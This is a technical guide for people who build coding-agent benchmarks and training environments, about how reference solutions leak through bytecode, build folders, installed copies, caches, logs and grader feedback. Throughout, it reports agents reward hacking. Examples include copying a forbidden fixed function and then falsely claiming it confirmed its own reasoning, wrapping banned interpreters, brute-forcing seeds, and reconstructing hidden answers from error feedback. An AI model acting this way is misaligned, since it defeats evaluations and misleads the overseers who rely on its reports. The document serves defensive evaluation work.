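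The comment about touching ranges, the blank lines and most of the formatting are gone. Python also calculates some constant expressions in advance, so `60 * 60` becomes 3600, and it drops type annotations on local variables. A reader can still work out much of the layout from the source positions of the instructions. *Code objects*, part of the interpreter's internal documentation, describes a table that gives the first and last line and column of each instruction.

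The missing parts don't affect what the function does. The docstring is usually the least valuable part that survives, at least in FeatureBench, where Zhou and colleagues already use the docstrings to write the task description.

### The limits of decompilers

A disassembler such as `dis` lists the bytecode instructions, while a decompiler tries to turn them back into source code. Python decompilers have two persistent problems.

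According to Python's *dis* documentation, bytecode is an implementation detail, and any release may add, remove or change instructions. A decompiler can therefore fail on a new Python version until somebody updates it.

The other problem is recovering loops and conditions. Early versions of Python compiled each structure to a recognisable pattern, but later ones rearrange the jumps to make programs faster. *decompyle3* was written for this reason, according to its description, as a rewrite of an older decompiler, uncompyle6. In practice it covers only Python 3.7 and 3.8. *pylingual* (2026) supports Python 3.6 and later, but the local version may get the control flow wrong more often than the project's web service. *Decompyle++*, by Hansen and Pogue, includes a separate disassembler, which is useful when the decompiler fails.

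Language models can help with some of these failures. pychd is a decompiler that works from fixed rules and can pass its result to a model for rewriting. Its author advises measuring the two stages separately, on code the model cannot have seen, because the model may otherwise recall a well-known function from its training data instead of recovering it from the bytecode. Someone investigating a leak faces the same ambiguity when an agent opens a `.pyc` file from a popular library and then writes the right answer.

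An agent without network access can't install a decompiler, but it doesn't need one for a function like `merge_spans`. It can read the disassembly, write its own version, compile that with the same Python, and compare the instructions. Any difference shows which line to correct. This becomes laborious for a feature of several hundred lines, but the agent can still learn how the original was organised from the names and constants.

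### Bytecode of hidden tests

Deleting a test file leaves its bytecode behind, just as deleting a source file does. The test runner pytest rewrites the `assert` statements in test files so that it can print detailed error messages, and it saves the compiled result under its own name, such as `test_merge.cpython-313-pytest-8.4.1.pyc`. A script that deletes only files with the names Python itself would use will miss it.

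The test for `merge_spans` has the constants (1, 4), (3, 9) and (1, 9). The bytecode instructions show that the first two are the input and the third is the expected result. An agent could return that result directly or use it to check honest work. Unlike the function name, these numbers are not stored as text, so searching the image for "(1, 9)" will not find them.

Other files reveal less. The `.pytest_cache` directory contains a list of the tests pytest has run, and a test name like `test_touching_ranges_merge` can be a useful clue on its own.

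### `build/lib` and the cases in Maco-RL

Bytecode takes some effort to read, but many Python projects also leave a plain copy of their source. When someone runs `pip install .` on a project that uses setuptools, a common build tool, setuptools copies the package to `build/lib` and packs it from there. The folder often stays in the project directory, and Git usually ignores it. In the `intervals` task, `build/lib/intervals/spans.py` would be the complete 4,812-byte file. If the builder had deleted the whole module and then reinstalled the project, setuptools could have packed the old copy into the new installation.

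Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Maco-RL* that a model found such a copy in `build/lib` during training and copied the implementation into the target directory. Maco-RL trains one model on several kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, a collection of feature-development tasks that the team built by adapting FeatureBench's construction method. Several of the team had helped to create FeatureBench.

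The second case comes from FeatureBench. During an evaluation, a model recovered the missing code from another directory containing the project's source, then had to repair import errors. In a third case, on a Django task from SWE-bench, the model took the fix from the Git history.

Zhang and colleagues responded by removing build outputs, installed copies of the target projects, parallel source directories and any Git history that exposed a fix. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before grading, so that an agent couldn't change its score by editing them. They give three examples of models exploiting leftover copies in early training and evaluation, but don't report how many tasks contained leftovers or how many rollouts used them.

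Even if agents rarely copy the answer, the copying could affect training. The training method runs eight rollouts of each task and compares each reward with the average of the other seven. If one agent copies the answer and the others fail, the copying agent gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others gets 0 − 1/7, or about −0.14. Training then makes the copying agent's actions more likely. This can easily happen on hard tasks. A screening model failed all eight attempts at 2,559 of 3,096 feature-development tasks, so the only successful rollout on such a task may be the one that found a copy.

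The system also gives more sampling weight to tasks that the model solves occasionally. A task with one success in eight attempts gets about 80 times the weight of a task with eight successes. This is sensible when the success reflects a skill the model is just acquiring, but if it came from a leftover file, the system would keep sampling the leaky task. Zhang and colleagues found their leaks early, so this calculation illustrates what an undetected leak could do rather than what happened in their final runs.

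### Build outputs in other languages

The outputs of other languages also range from complete source to machine code.

| Output | What an agent can read | Can it run or link the old code? |
|---|---|---|
| Java class files and jars | Close to the source after decompiling | Yes |
| Object files and static libraries with debug information | Machine code, with variable names, types and line numbers | Yes |
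| Object files and static libraries without debug information | Machine code and the names of callable functions | Yes |
| Compressed JavaScript bundle | Working code with short, meaningless names | Yes |
| Source map with embedded source | The complete source | No |
| HTML coverage report | The complete source of each measured file | No |
| Raw coverage data | Usually file names and line numbers | No |

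A Java compiler writes a `.class` file for each class, and a jar is a zip archive of such files. Both are usually in `target/` or `build/`. Class files keep the names and types of methods and fields, and their bytecode stays close to the source, so decompilers generally do better with Java than with Python. Compilation removes comments, and local variable names survive only if the compiler included them, which the build tool Maven requests by default. Some projects also produce a second jar, with a name ending in `-sources.jar`, that contains the source files.

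C and C++ compilers produce object files, and a static library is an archive of them. Recovering a function's source from machine code is much harder than from Java or Python bytecode. Programs such as Ghidra can produce C-like text, but without debug information they have to use made-up variable names. Debug information supplies the real names and usually the source file's path, though not its text. The Clang compiler has an option that embeds the text as well.

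An agent that only needs to pass the tests can instead link its program to the old object file. Removing debug information doesn't prevent this.

An old object file can also spoil the task without any action by the agent. Make, a build program for C, recompiles a source file only if it is newer than its object file, whereas Python recompiles after any change in the source file's modification time. If the builder restores the starting state from an archive that preserves old modification times, Make may skip recompiling and link the object files from the solved version. The builder should delete the object files and recompile the starting state before checking that the hidden tests fail.

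### Source maps and coverage reports

JavaScript build tools often combine many files into one and shorten identifiers. They can also write a source map, which relates positions in the output to positions in the original files so that developers can trace errors. The optional `sourcesContent` field of a source map holds the full text of the original files, including comments. Without that field, an agent gets file names, positions and some of the original identifiers. Deleting every file that ends in `.map` does not always remove all source maps, because some tools append the map to the JavaScript file in encoded form.

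Coverage tools record which lines of a program run during the tests. A builder may generate a coverage report from the solved version to check that the hidden tests reach the removed feature. For Python, the `.coverage` file normally contains only file names and line numbers, but the HTML report in `htmlcov/` displays each source file in full and colours the lines that ran. For `intervals`, it would show `merge_spans` with its comment intact. HTML reports for JavaScript and Java commonly include the source too, as do the `.gcov` files that the GNU compiler's coverage tool writes for C.

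### Compiler caches

Compilers and related tools also keep caches to avoid repeating work, often in a hidden folder or the user's home directory, so a search limited to the project folder can miss them. The C compiler cache ccache mainly stores object files, and Go's build cache stores compiled packages. Some JavaScript tools cache transformed source code under `node_modules/.cache`, where much of the original may still be readable.

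Type checker caches store information about functions but not their bodies. The cache that Cursor's model decoded was of this kind. Such a cache reveals little when the task description already specifies the interface, as it does in FeatureBench, but more when working out the interface is part of the task.

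## Installed copies, package caches and system programs

A builder can remove `merge_spans` from the source folder, delete every build output, and still leave the function in a copy that an installer put somewhere else. These copies are usually plain source code, comments included, and an agent can find them by looking up the module's path in Python.

### Ordinary and editable installs

Running `pip install .` in the `intervals` project builds a package from the source and unpacks it into `site-packages`, the folder where Python keeps installed libraries. The container then has two copies of `spans.py`. Deleting `merge_spans` from `/work/intervals/spans.py` shortens that file to 3,977 bytes, but the installed copy still contains the function and remains at 4,812 bytes.

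An editable install (`pip install -e .`) puts a link in `site-packages` instead, typically a small file with the path of the working folder. Python then runs the source in `/work` directly, and edits take effect without a new installation. To see which kind an image has, the builder can run this from outside the project:

```
cd / && python -c "import intervals.spans as s; print(s.__file__)"
```

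If the command prints `/work/intervals/spans.py`, the install is editable. A path in `site-packages` means there is a second copy. The command prints only the path of the copy that Python would import, so there may be others.

Testing the starting state doesn't reliably reveal an installed copy. Running `python -m hidden_tests` from `/work` makes Python search the current folder first, so the test uses the shortened file and fails as it should, even though the complete copy is still in `site-packages`. Some test runners don't search the current folder first, so Python may import the installed copy instead. The hidden test then passes before the agent has done anything, which alerts the builder to the problem.

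*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which agents delete obsolete code. The team builds each environment and runs the tests on a clean, current version of a project, then inserts old code that its developers had removed. An ordinary install would have been especially harmful here because it would have left a clean copy in `site-packages`, which an agent could compare with the working folder to get a list of the lines to delete. The team instructs the model that writes the build recipes to prefer installs tied to the working folder over "a detached packaged copy". The stated reason is that tests must run against the agent's edits, but this also avoids the leak.

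The harder version of FeatureBench, in which Zhou and colleagues delete the whole repository from the image, also benefits from editable installs. Deleting the folder leaves only a broken link in `site-packages`, whereas an ordinary install would have left the entire project there.

*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs agents find with the ones maintainers later fixed, has a useful recipe. It first installs a list of dependencies with fixed versions, then copies in the repository and runs:

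```
pip install --no-cache-dir --no-deps -e .
```

The first option stops pip from keeping its downloads, and the second stops it from installing anything beyond the fixed list. Some projects derive their version number from Git tags, so the recipe also has the builder supply the number by hand when the Git history is removed. A wrong number can cause a leak later. If `intervals` reports version 0.0 and another package requires at least 2.0, pip may replace the link with a published release that contains `merge_spans`.

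### The Mako lexer in a `.tox` folder

A virtual environment is a folder with its own Python and its own `site-packages`. Developers use several to keep projects apart or to test one project with different Python versions. The test runner tox creates them automatically in a folder called `.tox` and by default installs an ordinary copy of the project in each. An editable install in the main environment does not change these copies. Git usually ignores `.tox`, so a reset leaves these environments in place.

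*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an agent that used such a copy. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents write code that works and is secure. In one task, the agent had to write a function for Mako, a Python library for text templates. The function was part of Mako's lexer, which splits a template into its elements. A secure version had to avoid patterns that take extremely long to match on certain inputs, since an attacker could use such inputs to overload a server.

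The prompt told agents to rely on their own reasoning. It prohibited inspecting the Git history, searching the web for the project's code and cloning repositories, as well as "any other method of recovering an existing fix". Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, looked in the `.tox` environment instead. It imported `mako.lexer`, printed the module's path, and called `inspect.getsource(Lexer.match_tag_start)`, a standard Python function that returns an object's source code. The result was the complete, fixed function from this file:

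```
/project/.tox/py/lib/python3.10/site-packages/mako/lexer.py
```

The agent then wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the transcript for the copy to confirm. The submitted code matched the installed function character for character, including a comment referring to issue 366.

Compagna doesn't explain how the fixed version got into `.tox`. Most likely, someone ran tox on the solved version before creating the starting state. Endor Labs's automated checks didn't yet cover copies in the workspace, so it found the case only after unusually good scores prompted a closer review. After extending the checks, it confirmed 182 cases of cheating across the leaderboard. Only six involved workspace leakage, while 137 came from fixes that models remembered from training. Installed copies were therefore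 a minor cause of cheating in this benchmark, though the number also depends on how many images contained one, which he doesn't report.

FeatureBench's log check would have missed the Mako agent, which read a file outside Python's main library directory. It can also flag an innocent agent that opens an unrelated library to see how it works. Deleting the copy is more reliable than trying to recognise every way of reading it.

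The same applies to other tools that create environments. A search should include `.nox`, `.venv`, Conda's environment folders, and the cache in the user's home directory, where the package manager Poetry keeps its environments by default.

### Package caches and later releases

Uninstalling a package doesn't remove the download it came from. Suppose the `intervals` builder first installed the published release to get its dependencies, then uninstalled it and made an editable install of the starting state. `site-packages` would no longer contain the release, but pip's cache still could. Pip stores downloads under names derived from a hash, so a search for files called `intervals` may not find it. A downloaded Python package is normally a zip archive, so an agent can read it by unzipping the cached files.

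Other package managers make this easier. Rust's Cargo unpacks each dependency's source into `~/.cargo/registry/src/`, and Go keeps readable source in its module cache. Yang and colleagues saw agents use both in early ProgramBench trials with internet access. Some installed the project they were supposed to recreate and read its source from the cache.

Reading a cache isn't always cheating, however. In a task to rebuild the Rust program handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the cached source of libraries that handlr uses, such as `clap` and `xdg-mime`. Of nine language-model judges, five called this a forbidden source lookup and four called it legitimate. For ordinary repair tasks, the four have the better argument, because developers routinely read their dependencies. The task builder should check the cache for the target project and for any other project that includes a copy of it, but need not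 remove every library. ProgramBench mostly avoids the question because all its tasks start from the same base image, with nothing task-specific installed.

Pip can install a later release as a dependency of another package. If a test plugin depends on `intervals` and is installed first, pip fetches a release of `intervals`, usually the newest compatible one. The editable install then replaces that release in `site-packages`, but the download may stay in the cache. If the plugin has its own virtual environment, the full release remains there. When part of the harness runs inside the container, its dependencies may also include the package that the task is about. For example, many Python programs use the template library Jinja2, which is a common subject of coding tasks.

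Some packages also contain copies of other projects under a different path. Pip, for example, includes a copy of `packaging`, which parses version numbers, in `pip/_vendor`. FeatureBench has tasks from `packaging`, so an image for one of those tasks may contain much of the removed code if it has pip, even though a list of installed packages doesn't show the copy. The builder can find such copies by searching for names or distinctive lines from the reference solution instead of the package name.

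*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on upgrading a Python package through a series of releases, so each answer is close to a published release. Its 12 chains cover nine packages, including pytest, `attrs`, `urllib3` and Jinja2. The team builds the agent's container from the first version in the chain and grades in a separate container built from the target version, which keeps the target release off the agent's disk. The team also disables package installation and blocks the Python package index.

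If a copy has to stay in the image, the builder can hide it. *Same Model, Different Harness* masks such copies on SWE-bench Verified, then runs a check that prevents the agent from starting if there is a problem with the base commit, user account, Docker socket or network access. A builder who uses this approach should add a test that the agent's account cannot read the masked files.

### System programs that are newer than the bug

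Installers for system software can also bring in a later version of the program being fixed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task that Cursor ran, based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line JSON processor. The agent first tried to reproduce the bug, but it used the system's installed copy of jq, which was newer than the task's source code, and the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

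The program leaked very little information in this case. It contained no readable source, and most models could already infer that a bug reported in 2019 had since been fixed. The program's effect on the agent's behaviour was a worse problem than the leak, at least in an environment where the agent could search for the fix.

An agent can also run a newer installed version of the program on any input to see the expected output and compare it with its own version's, which is useful if the hidden tests check exact output. A builder may install jq just to process JSON in a set-up script and not connect it with the task. It is best to uninstall jq afterwards or install the version that matches the starting state. If the agent needs jq to inspect other data, a copy compiled from the starting state is enough.

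### Leftover interpreters and libraries in tasks from scratch

Some tasks ask for a kind of program that already has many implementations, such as a database server or a compiler. Any working implementation in the image can then serve as a solution, even if the task's author neither wrote it nor added it. *Avalon-M1* describes training that includes a family of these tasks and gives several examples. The tasks specify the programming language and score the result on hidden test cases.

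One group of agents had to write a Redis server, a kind of database, in Rust. They submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. The sandbox that should have prevented this had never worked because it failed to start under the permissions available, and the grader silently ran the program with access to the whole file system. The image also still contained a Python interpreter left by the installer uv. It was not on `PATH`, so typing `python` wouldn't have started it, but a program could call it by its full path.

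In another task, the agents had to write a Markdown parser in Go. They found a Markdown library in GOROOT, the folder where Go is installed, and copied it into their project under a new package name. A reimplementation of Git in Python passed three-way merges to `diff3`, a standard Unix program. A C compiler produced programs that called the existing compiler, gcc.

The team responded by removing interpreters from the images for the Rust tasks. The image build now fails if any Python executable remains in the file system. The check recognises executables by their ELF header instead of their name, so it also finds interpreters that have been renamed or put in an unusual folder. ELF is the standard format for Linux programs, and every ELF file begins with the bytes `7F 45 4C 46`. The header alone can't distinguish Python from other programs, so the check presumably also looks for something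 typical of Python, such as the names of its internal functions. An interpreter inside a compressed archive would still need a separate search.

Some programs that can produce the answers have to stay in the image because the task needs them, and the next best protection is to test on new inputs. The toolchain for the C compiler task, for example, uses gcc to assemble and link programs. One agent ran gcc on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table, so it could look them up instead of compiling. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch this, but the table lookup ignored both changes. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. More thorough rewriting of the test programs made the lookup miss 98.6% of the time, and the team considers new programs for each build the complete fix.

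### Projects that their own tools need

Deleting the second copy is harder when the environment depends on the project under repair. FeatureBench includes tasks from pytest, which runs the tests, and from setuptools, which installs packages. Its setuptools tasks remove 3,283 lines on average. *SWE-Chain* has two pytest chains, and RepoClean has four pytest tasks. The agent can read the answer if the builder leaves a complete pytest in `site-packages`, but the tests cannot run without a working copy.

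Compiled extensions cause a similar problem. Scientific libraries such as pandas contain parts written in C or Cython, a Python-like language that compiles to C, and won't import without them. If the removed feature is pure Python, the builder can keep the compiled files. This is mostly the case in FeatureBench, because the tracing tool it uses to select functions records calls to Python code. If the feature is in the compiled part, the builder has to recompile the starting state. For Cython, the builder also has to delete the generated C files, since they normally include the original source lines as comments.

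There are four main ways to handle a project that its own tools need.

| Choice | In its favour | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Editable install of the starting state | There is no second copy, and edits take effect at once | The tool fails if the starting state or an edit breaks it |
| An older release, from before the feature | The agent has a working tool that cannot contain the answer | The old release may not run the current tests or support the Python version |
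| The installed copy with the target module stripped out | The compiled extensions and the rest of the tool keep working | The builder must find every copy and its bytecode, and other modules may need the missing one |
| The complete tool in another container | The agent cannot read it | The agent needs another way to run tests, or has to work without them |

An editable install is the best starting point if the tool still works without the feature. In FeatureBench's pytest tasks, pytest's central functions should still be present, because the pass-to-pass tests need them. But FeatureBench marks a task as solved when the pytest command exits without an error. If pytest is an editable install, the agent has been editing the program that reports the result. The grader should start the agent's pytest from a separate, trusted program and compare the individual test results with the expected ones.

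An older release suits tasks based on a real bug fix or upgrade, because a working version from before the change exists. *SWE-Chain*'s agent containers are similar, since they start from the first version in the chain. If a feature has been in the project for ten years, a release without it may be too old to run.

Stripping works well when the installed copy supplies a compiled extension. In `intervals`, the builder would replace the installed `spans.py` with the 3,977-byte version, delete its bytecode, and leave the compiled files alone. The builder can instead copy the compiled files into the working folder and remove the rest of the installed package, which leaves fewer places to check.

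Moving the tool to another container gives the strongest protection but takes the most work. The agent could send its code to a service that runs the visible tests and returns the results, but someone has to build that service and make sure its error messages don't include the tool's source. A separate container is worthwhile even if it is used only for grading.

### Reference programs that the task supplies on purpose

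An image may contain a complete implementation on purpose. ProgramBench gives the agent a compiled program to run so that it can work out how the program behaves. The tests check only behaviour that the program shows, so the intended method is to run it on many inputs. The agent isn't meant to read the program's machine code or submit the program as its answer.

Unlike with a leftover copy, the author chose what the agent may do with the program and designed the environment accordingly. Yang and colleagues set the file's permissions to 111, which lets every account run the program but stops ordinary accounts from reading it or opening it in a decompiler. Root can usually read a file whatever its permissions, so the method requires an agent account without that power. It would not have worked in the *Avalon-M1* environments, where agents have a root shell that can override file permissions.

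Before grading, ProgramBench deletes every file in the submission whose hash matches the original program. This prevents an agent from submitting the original program with a small wrapper around it, but a hash identifies only exact copies. SQLite is one of the programs to rebuild, and most Python installations include a SQLite library that does much of the same work but has a different hash.

The instructions also forbid copying or wrapping the program, but agents can forget such rules in long runs. When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace it with a model-written summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, checked whether three ProgramBench rules remained in these summaries: no copying of the reference, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first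 summary and about two after the tenth. They used only two tasks, but the mechanism is general because the rules appeared only in the first message.

Yuan and colleagues rely partly on an instruction of this kind, telling RepoClean's agents not to search other folders for another copy of the project. The instruction makes a violation easier to judge afterwards, but the Mako case shows that it doesn't make a leftover copy safe. A builder who knows where such a copy is should delete it.

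## Leftover scripts, settings files, logs and error messages

Many leftovers are ordinary text, such as a script that writes the solution, a settings file that contains the answer, or a test log. An agent can find them with `ls` and `grep` and read them directly. The grader's messages to the agent can contain the same information, so cleaning the disk is not always enough.

### Scripts and notes from the build

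A solution script can easily end up in an image when the build copies too many files. In Harbor's layout, the build context (the folder the image builder can copy from) is supposed to be only `environment/`. If the builder uses the task's top folder instead, `COPY . /app` also copies `solution/` and `tests/`, unless an ignore file excludes them. In the `intervals` task, the agent would then find the solution script at `/app/solution/solve.sh`.

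Temporary folders are another common place for leftovers. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 agent runs from 15 benchmarks. In one run, the task came from SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, and involved SSH connections in Ansible, a server-management program. The container had a Git checkout under `/tmp` with both the fixed code and the hidden tests. The agent extracted the test file and ran it, then checked that every source file it had changed was identical to the fixed version. The auditors had selected the SWE-bench Pro runs because they looked suspicious, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

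Command-line tools can also save backups that the builder didn't ask for. For example, a builder might remove `merge_spans` by applying the reference patch in reverse. If the surrounding lines don't match exactly, the GNU `patch` program keeps the previous version as `spans.py.orig`, which would be the full 4,812-byte file.

When AI agents build the environment, they may leave plans, draft tests and patches in it. Ye and colleagues' clean-up covers files left by these agents, as well as compiled outputs and cached copies. The agent's harness may also save a transcript. Claude Code, for example, stores its sessions under `~/.claude/projects`. If it wrote the reference solution inside the container, the transcript contains that solution and probably the failed drafts.

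### Test generators and their seeds

Builders often generate test cases with a script. For `intervals`, the builder might write `make_cases.py`, which draws 200 random lists of ranges and records what `merge_spans` returns for each. The script needs a working `merge_spans`, so it may include a copy of the function.

Even without that copy, an agent can use the script to recover the hidden inputs if it also knows the seed, the number that determines the random sequence. It would still need a correct function to work out the expected results, except in some tasks where the random generator also determines the answer.

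Shao and colleagues describe such a case, which they built to test their audit method. The task was a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The seed was a visible command-line setting. One agent assumed the seed was 42. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one matched the first round's data, then calculated the payoffs and picked the best option every time. This raised the score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0.

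Deleting the seed from the image is not enough if an agent can try every likely value. A randomly chosen 128-bit seed makes that search impossible in practice. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, one agent tried to find private generator seeds by brute force and failed. Exploit attempts of any kind occurred in only 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%).

An agent can also adapt to a seed without knowing its value. During the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve their work over many submissions, the grader for a walking-robot task always used the same simulated episode. Agents could tune the robot for that episode instead of teaching it to walk in general, so the team switched to several hidden seeds.

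### Answers in settings and data files

A settings file may contain the answer because the grader reads it from there. In the Cybench leak that CAISI reported, someone had accidentally left a task's flag in the configuration file. The flag is a secret string that agents are supposed to obtain by breaking into a system or examining files.

The leak gave away the whole answer, since a Cybench agent only has to submit the flag. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 tasks, and none succeeded. Flags also tend to have a recognisable format. In another run, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough and searched it for "HTB", the beginning of the flag. The same search on the local disk could find a flag in a settings file.

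CAISI doesn't say how many runs used the configuration file. Hamin and Edelman, who summarise its findings, estimate that at least 0.3% of Cybench runs succeeded through cheating, but that figure covers flags and walkthroughs found on the internet. CAISI also says that OpenAI has described solution-related files left in an environment, but it doesn't name the task or model or say how often this happened. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends correcting configuration files and deleting any file that leaks a solution.

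Data files cause the same problem. Shao and colleagues examined all 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark of research and optimisation work. In one task, the agent had to train a small neural network to evaluate positions in a board game. The image build wrote the hidden test positions and their correct labels to `/tests/`, where the agent could read them. A program that returned those labels would have scored perfectly without any training.

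In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two tables. The builder had run a baseline program and stored the expected number of matches and a checksum in `/tests/`. The agent could have read and returned both values, but it wrote a real join without reading them. The score was therefore valid, although the task still needed repair.

### How often agents open a visible solution

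METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests its tasks on people and agents to make the tasks hard to cheat on. Even so, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) lists several ways models cheated, including getting hold of an existing implementation or the answer used to check their work.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how often agents open such files. They put the solution and hidden tests for each of 89 terminal tasks in a folder called `admin/` inside the agent's file system. A README explained what the files were for, and a monitor recorded every access to them. The table shows the share of runs with at least one access under three of the five prompts they tested.

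| Model | No added instruction | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to read `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

An explicit ban worked well for most models, but a builder can only ban a folder they know about. The general warning, which is closer to the situation with an accidental leftover, was much less effective. Half of the first accesses in those runs came in the first quarter of the run, which suggests that agents often find such files while still looking around.

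The ban also left room for interpretation. After running the solution script in one task, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files, not running them. In a run without any added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained a full solution. It told the user this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the tests.

These percentages probably overstate how often an agent would use an accidental leftover. The folder was easy to find, and its README explained its contents. The monitor also counted any access, even if the agent copied nothing, so a broad text search could trigger it. But the experiment shows that a solution in plain view affects a large share of runs, even with models that usually follow a direct prohibition.

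### Records of the validation run

Validation logs can also contain expected results. The log of a successful test run usually contains little more than test names, but pytest includes simple parameters in those names. If a test checks that "1h30m" equals 5,400 seconds, its name may be `test_parse[1h30m-5400]`, which contains both the input and the expected result. The parameters of a `merge_spans` test are lists, which pytest replaces with labels such as `spans0`.

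Besides the test names, `.pytest_cache` can contain a file called `lastfailed`. If the builder last ran the tests on the starting state, that file can list exactly the tests the agent has to make pass.

A snapshot file stores a program's output so that a test can compare it with the current output. Jest, a JavaScript test runner, keeps snapshots in a `__snapshots__` folder beside the tests. If the builder deletes the test file but leaves the folder, the agent can still read the full expected output, labelled with the test's name.

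Shell history is a risk when someone repairs a container by hand and then saves it as an image. Bash writes the commands of an interactive session to `.bash_history` when the session ends. If that person pasted in a command that created `solve.sh`, the history file may contain the whole script. Commands in an image recipe don't enter this file, because they don't run in an interactive shell.

### What a failed assertion reveals

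Expected values usually get into a log when a test fails. A failure on the starting state of `intervals` may reveal nothing, because the test can't import `merge_spans` and stops before it compares any results. But suppose the builder first tried a placeholder that returned its input unchanged. Pytest would print this, slightly shortened:

```
>   assert merge_spans([(1, 4), (3, 9)]) == [(1, 9)]
E   assert [(1, 4), (3, 9)] == [(1, 9)]
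E     At index 0 diff: (1, 4) != (1, 9)
```

The line marked `>` is the source code of the hidden test. The next line compares the placeholder's result with the expected one.

If three more tests failed in the same run, the log would describe most of the function:

| Input | Expected result | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| `[(1, 4), (3, 9)]` | `[(1, 9)]` | Overlapping ranges become one |
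| `[(1, 4), (4, 9)]` | `[(1, 9)]` | Ranges that only touch also become one |
| `[(5, 6), (1, 2)]` | `[(1, 2), (5, 6)]` | The result is in order |
| `[(1, 9), (2, 3)]` | `[(1, 9)]` | A range inside another disappears |

An agent could now write a correct function or store the four results in a lookup table. The log doesn't show that the real function keeps (1, 4) and (5, 9) separate, because the placeholder passes a test of that case. An agent might think these ranges should merge because no whole number lies between them.

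How much the log reveals depends on the task description. If the description already explains how to handle touching ranges and order the result, the log mostly makes hard-coding easier. For a feature of several hundred lines, a few results reveal little about how to write the code, but an agent can still use them to pass the tests they came from.

### Feedback, metadata and exceptions

Some environments let the agent submit its work several times and return a message after each attempt. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 of the 147 training environments (about 41%) leaked the reference solution to the model. By comparison, the team found 14 environments with solutions that agents could recover from files, repositories or the network.

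The information reached the model in three main ways:

- **Feedback text.** The grader's explanation of a failure included details of the hidden tests or the answer.
- **Result metadata.** The harness converted the whole result to text and added it to the conversation, including fields that the model didn't need.
- **Exception messages.** The environment showed errors to the agent so that it could try again, and the errors contained reference material.

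Metadata is easy to overlook because the person who writes the grader may never see the output the model receives. For `intervals`, a grader could return "incorrect" as its message and store `expected: [(1, 9)]` in a separate debugging field. If the harness sends the complete result to the model, the model receives the expected answer even though the message omits it.

SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software repair tasks, had a milder leak. After each failed submission, the environment listed every hidden test by name with its status. For example, an agent working on `merge_spans` could see that `test_touching_ranges_merge` had failed and work out what to change next. If the test names included parameters, the list could also reveal expected values. The *Avalon-M1* team limited the results to correctness, scores and counts.

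The leaks in these 60 environments range from hidden test names to complete answers and grading criteria. The figure counts environments rather than rollouts, so it doesn't show how often a model earned a reward by using the leaked information.

### How much feedback an agent should get

Even a message without expected values gives the agent some information. For a task with ten hidden tests, the table shows the most that one message can reveal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

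| Message after each submission | Possible messages | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed, or not | 2 | 1 bit |
| Number of tests passed | 11 | About 3.5 bits |
| Status of each test | 1,024 | 10 bits, plus anything in the test names |
| Expected values | No fixed limit | The answers |

The amount of information revealed depends as much on the number of submissions as on the content of each message. Five submissions that each return a count can reveal at most about 17 bits, but hundreds can reveal far more.

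An agent working on an early version of *EdgeBench* recovered hidden answers from the grader's feedback. The task was to predict the flow behind a cylinder, and the grader reported the absolute error for each case. The agent treated the errors as equations and reconstructed the targets over more than 400 submissions. For example, suppose the target is a single number. If the agent submits 10 and the error is 3, the target is either 7 or 13. If it then submits 13 and the error is 6, the target must be 7.

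The *EdgeBench* team responded by reducing or combining the feedback, limiting the number of submissions and adding waiting times between them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) explains that the benchmark also scores the agent's workspace at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results. Evaluators can therefore still collect detailed measurements.

However, short messages can make a grader fault look like the agent's mistake. If the grader looks for `intervals` in the wrong folder, the agent sees "0 of 10 tests passed", just as it would if its algorithm were wrong. The agent may then rewrite a correct function, and training may penalise good work. This concern is realistic, since the *Avalon-M1* team had to fix incorrect grading or broken tasks in 34 environments. Builders should keep the full error messages in a log outside the container and tell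 the agent whether its code failed to build, crashed, ran out of time or returned wrong results.

*OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark that allows three attempts, also illustrates the trade-off. Most subtasks still fell short of the required score after all three, and the first retry helped more than the second. Some of the improvement may have come from searching for an answer that passed instead of correcting the analysis, but the study didn't measure how much. It suggests giving feedback that identifies the faulty step without showing what a passing answer looks like.

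That advice is harder to follow for a small function, where telling the agent that `merge_spans` handles touching ranges incorrectly almost gives away the fix. A reasonable rule is that feedback may repeat any requirement in the task description but should not add new ones. The agent can also have a set of visible tests with complete error messages, as long as the hidden tests use different cases.

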